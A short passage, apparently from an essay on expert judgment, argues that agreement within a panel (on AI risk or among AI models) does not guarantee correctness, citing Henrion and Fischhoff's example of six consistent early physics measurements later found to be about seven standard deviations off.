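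Panels on AI risk as a whole disagree far too widely to show this sign. It is more likely to appear within groups that share a background, or among AI models. A panel can also pass every check and still be wrong. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, all from before 1973, of a quantity that reflects a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, as honest independent measurements should. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found an explanation in the experimental procedures.
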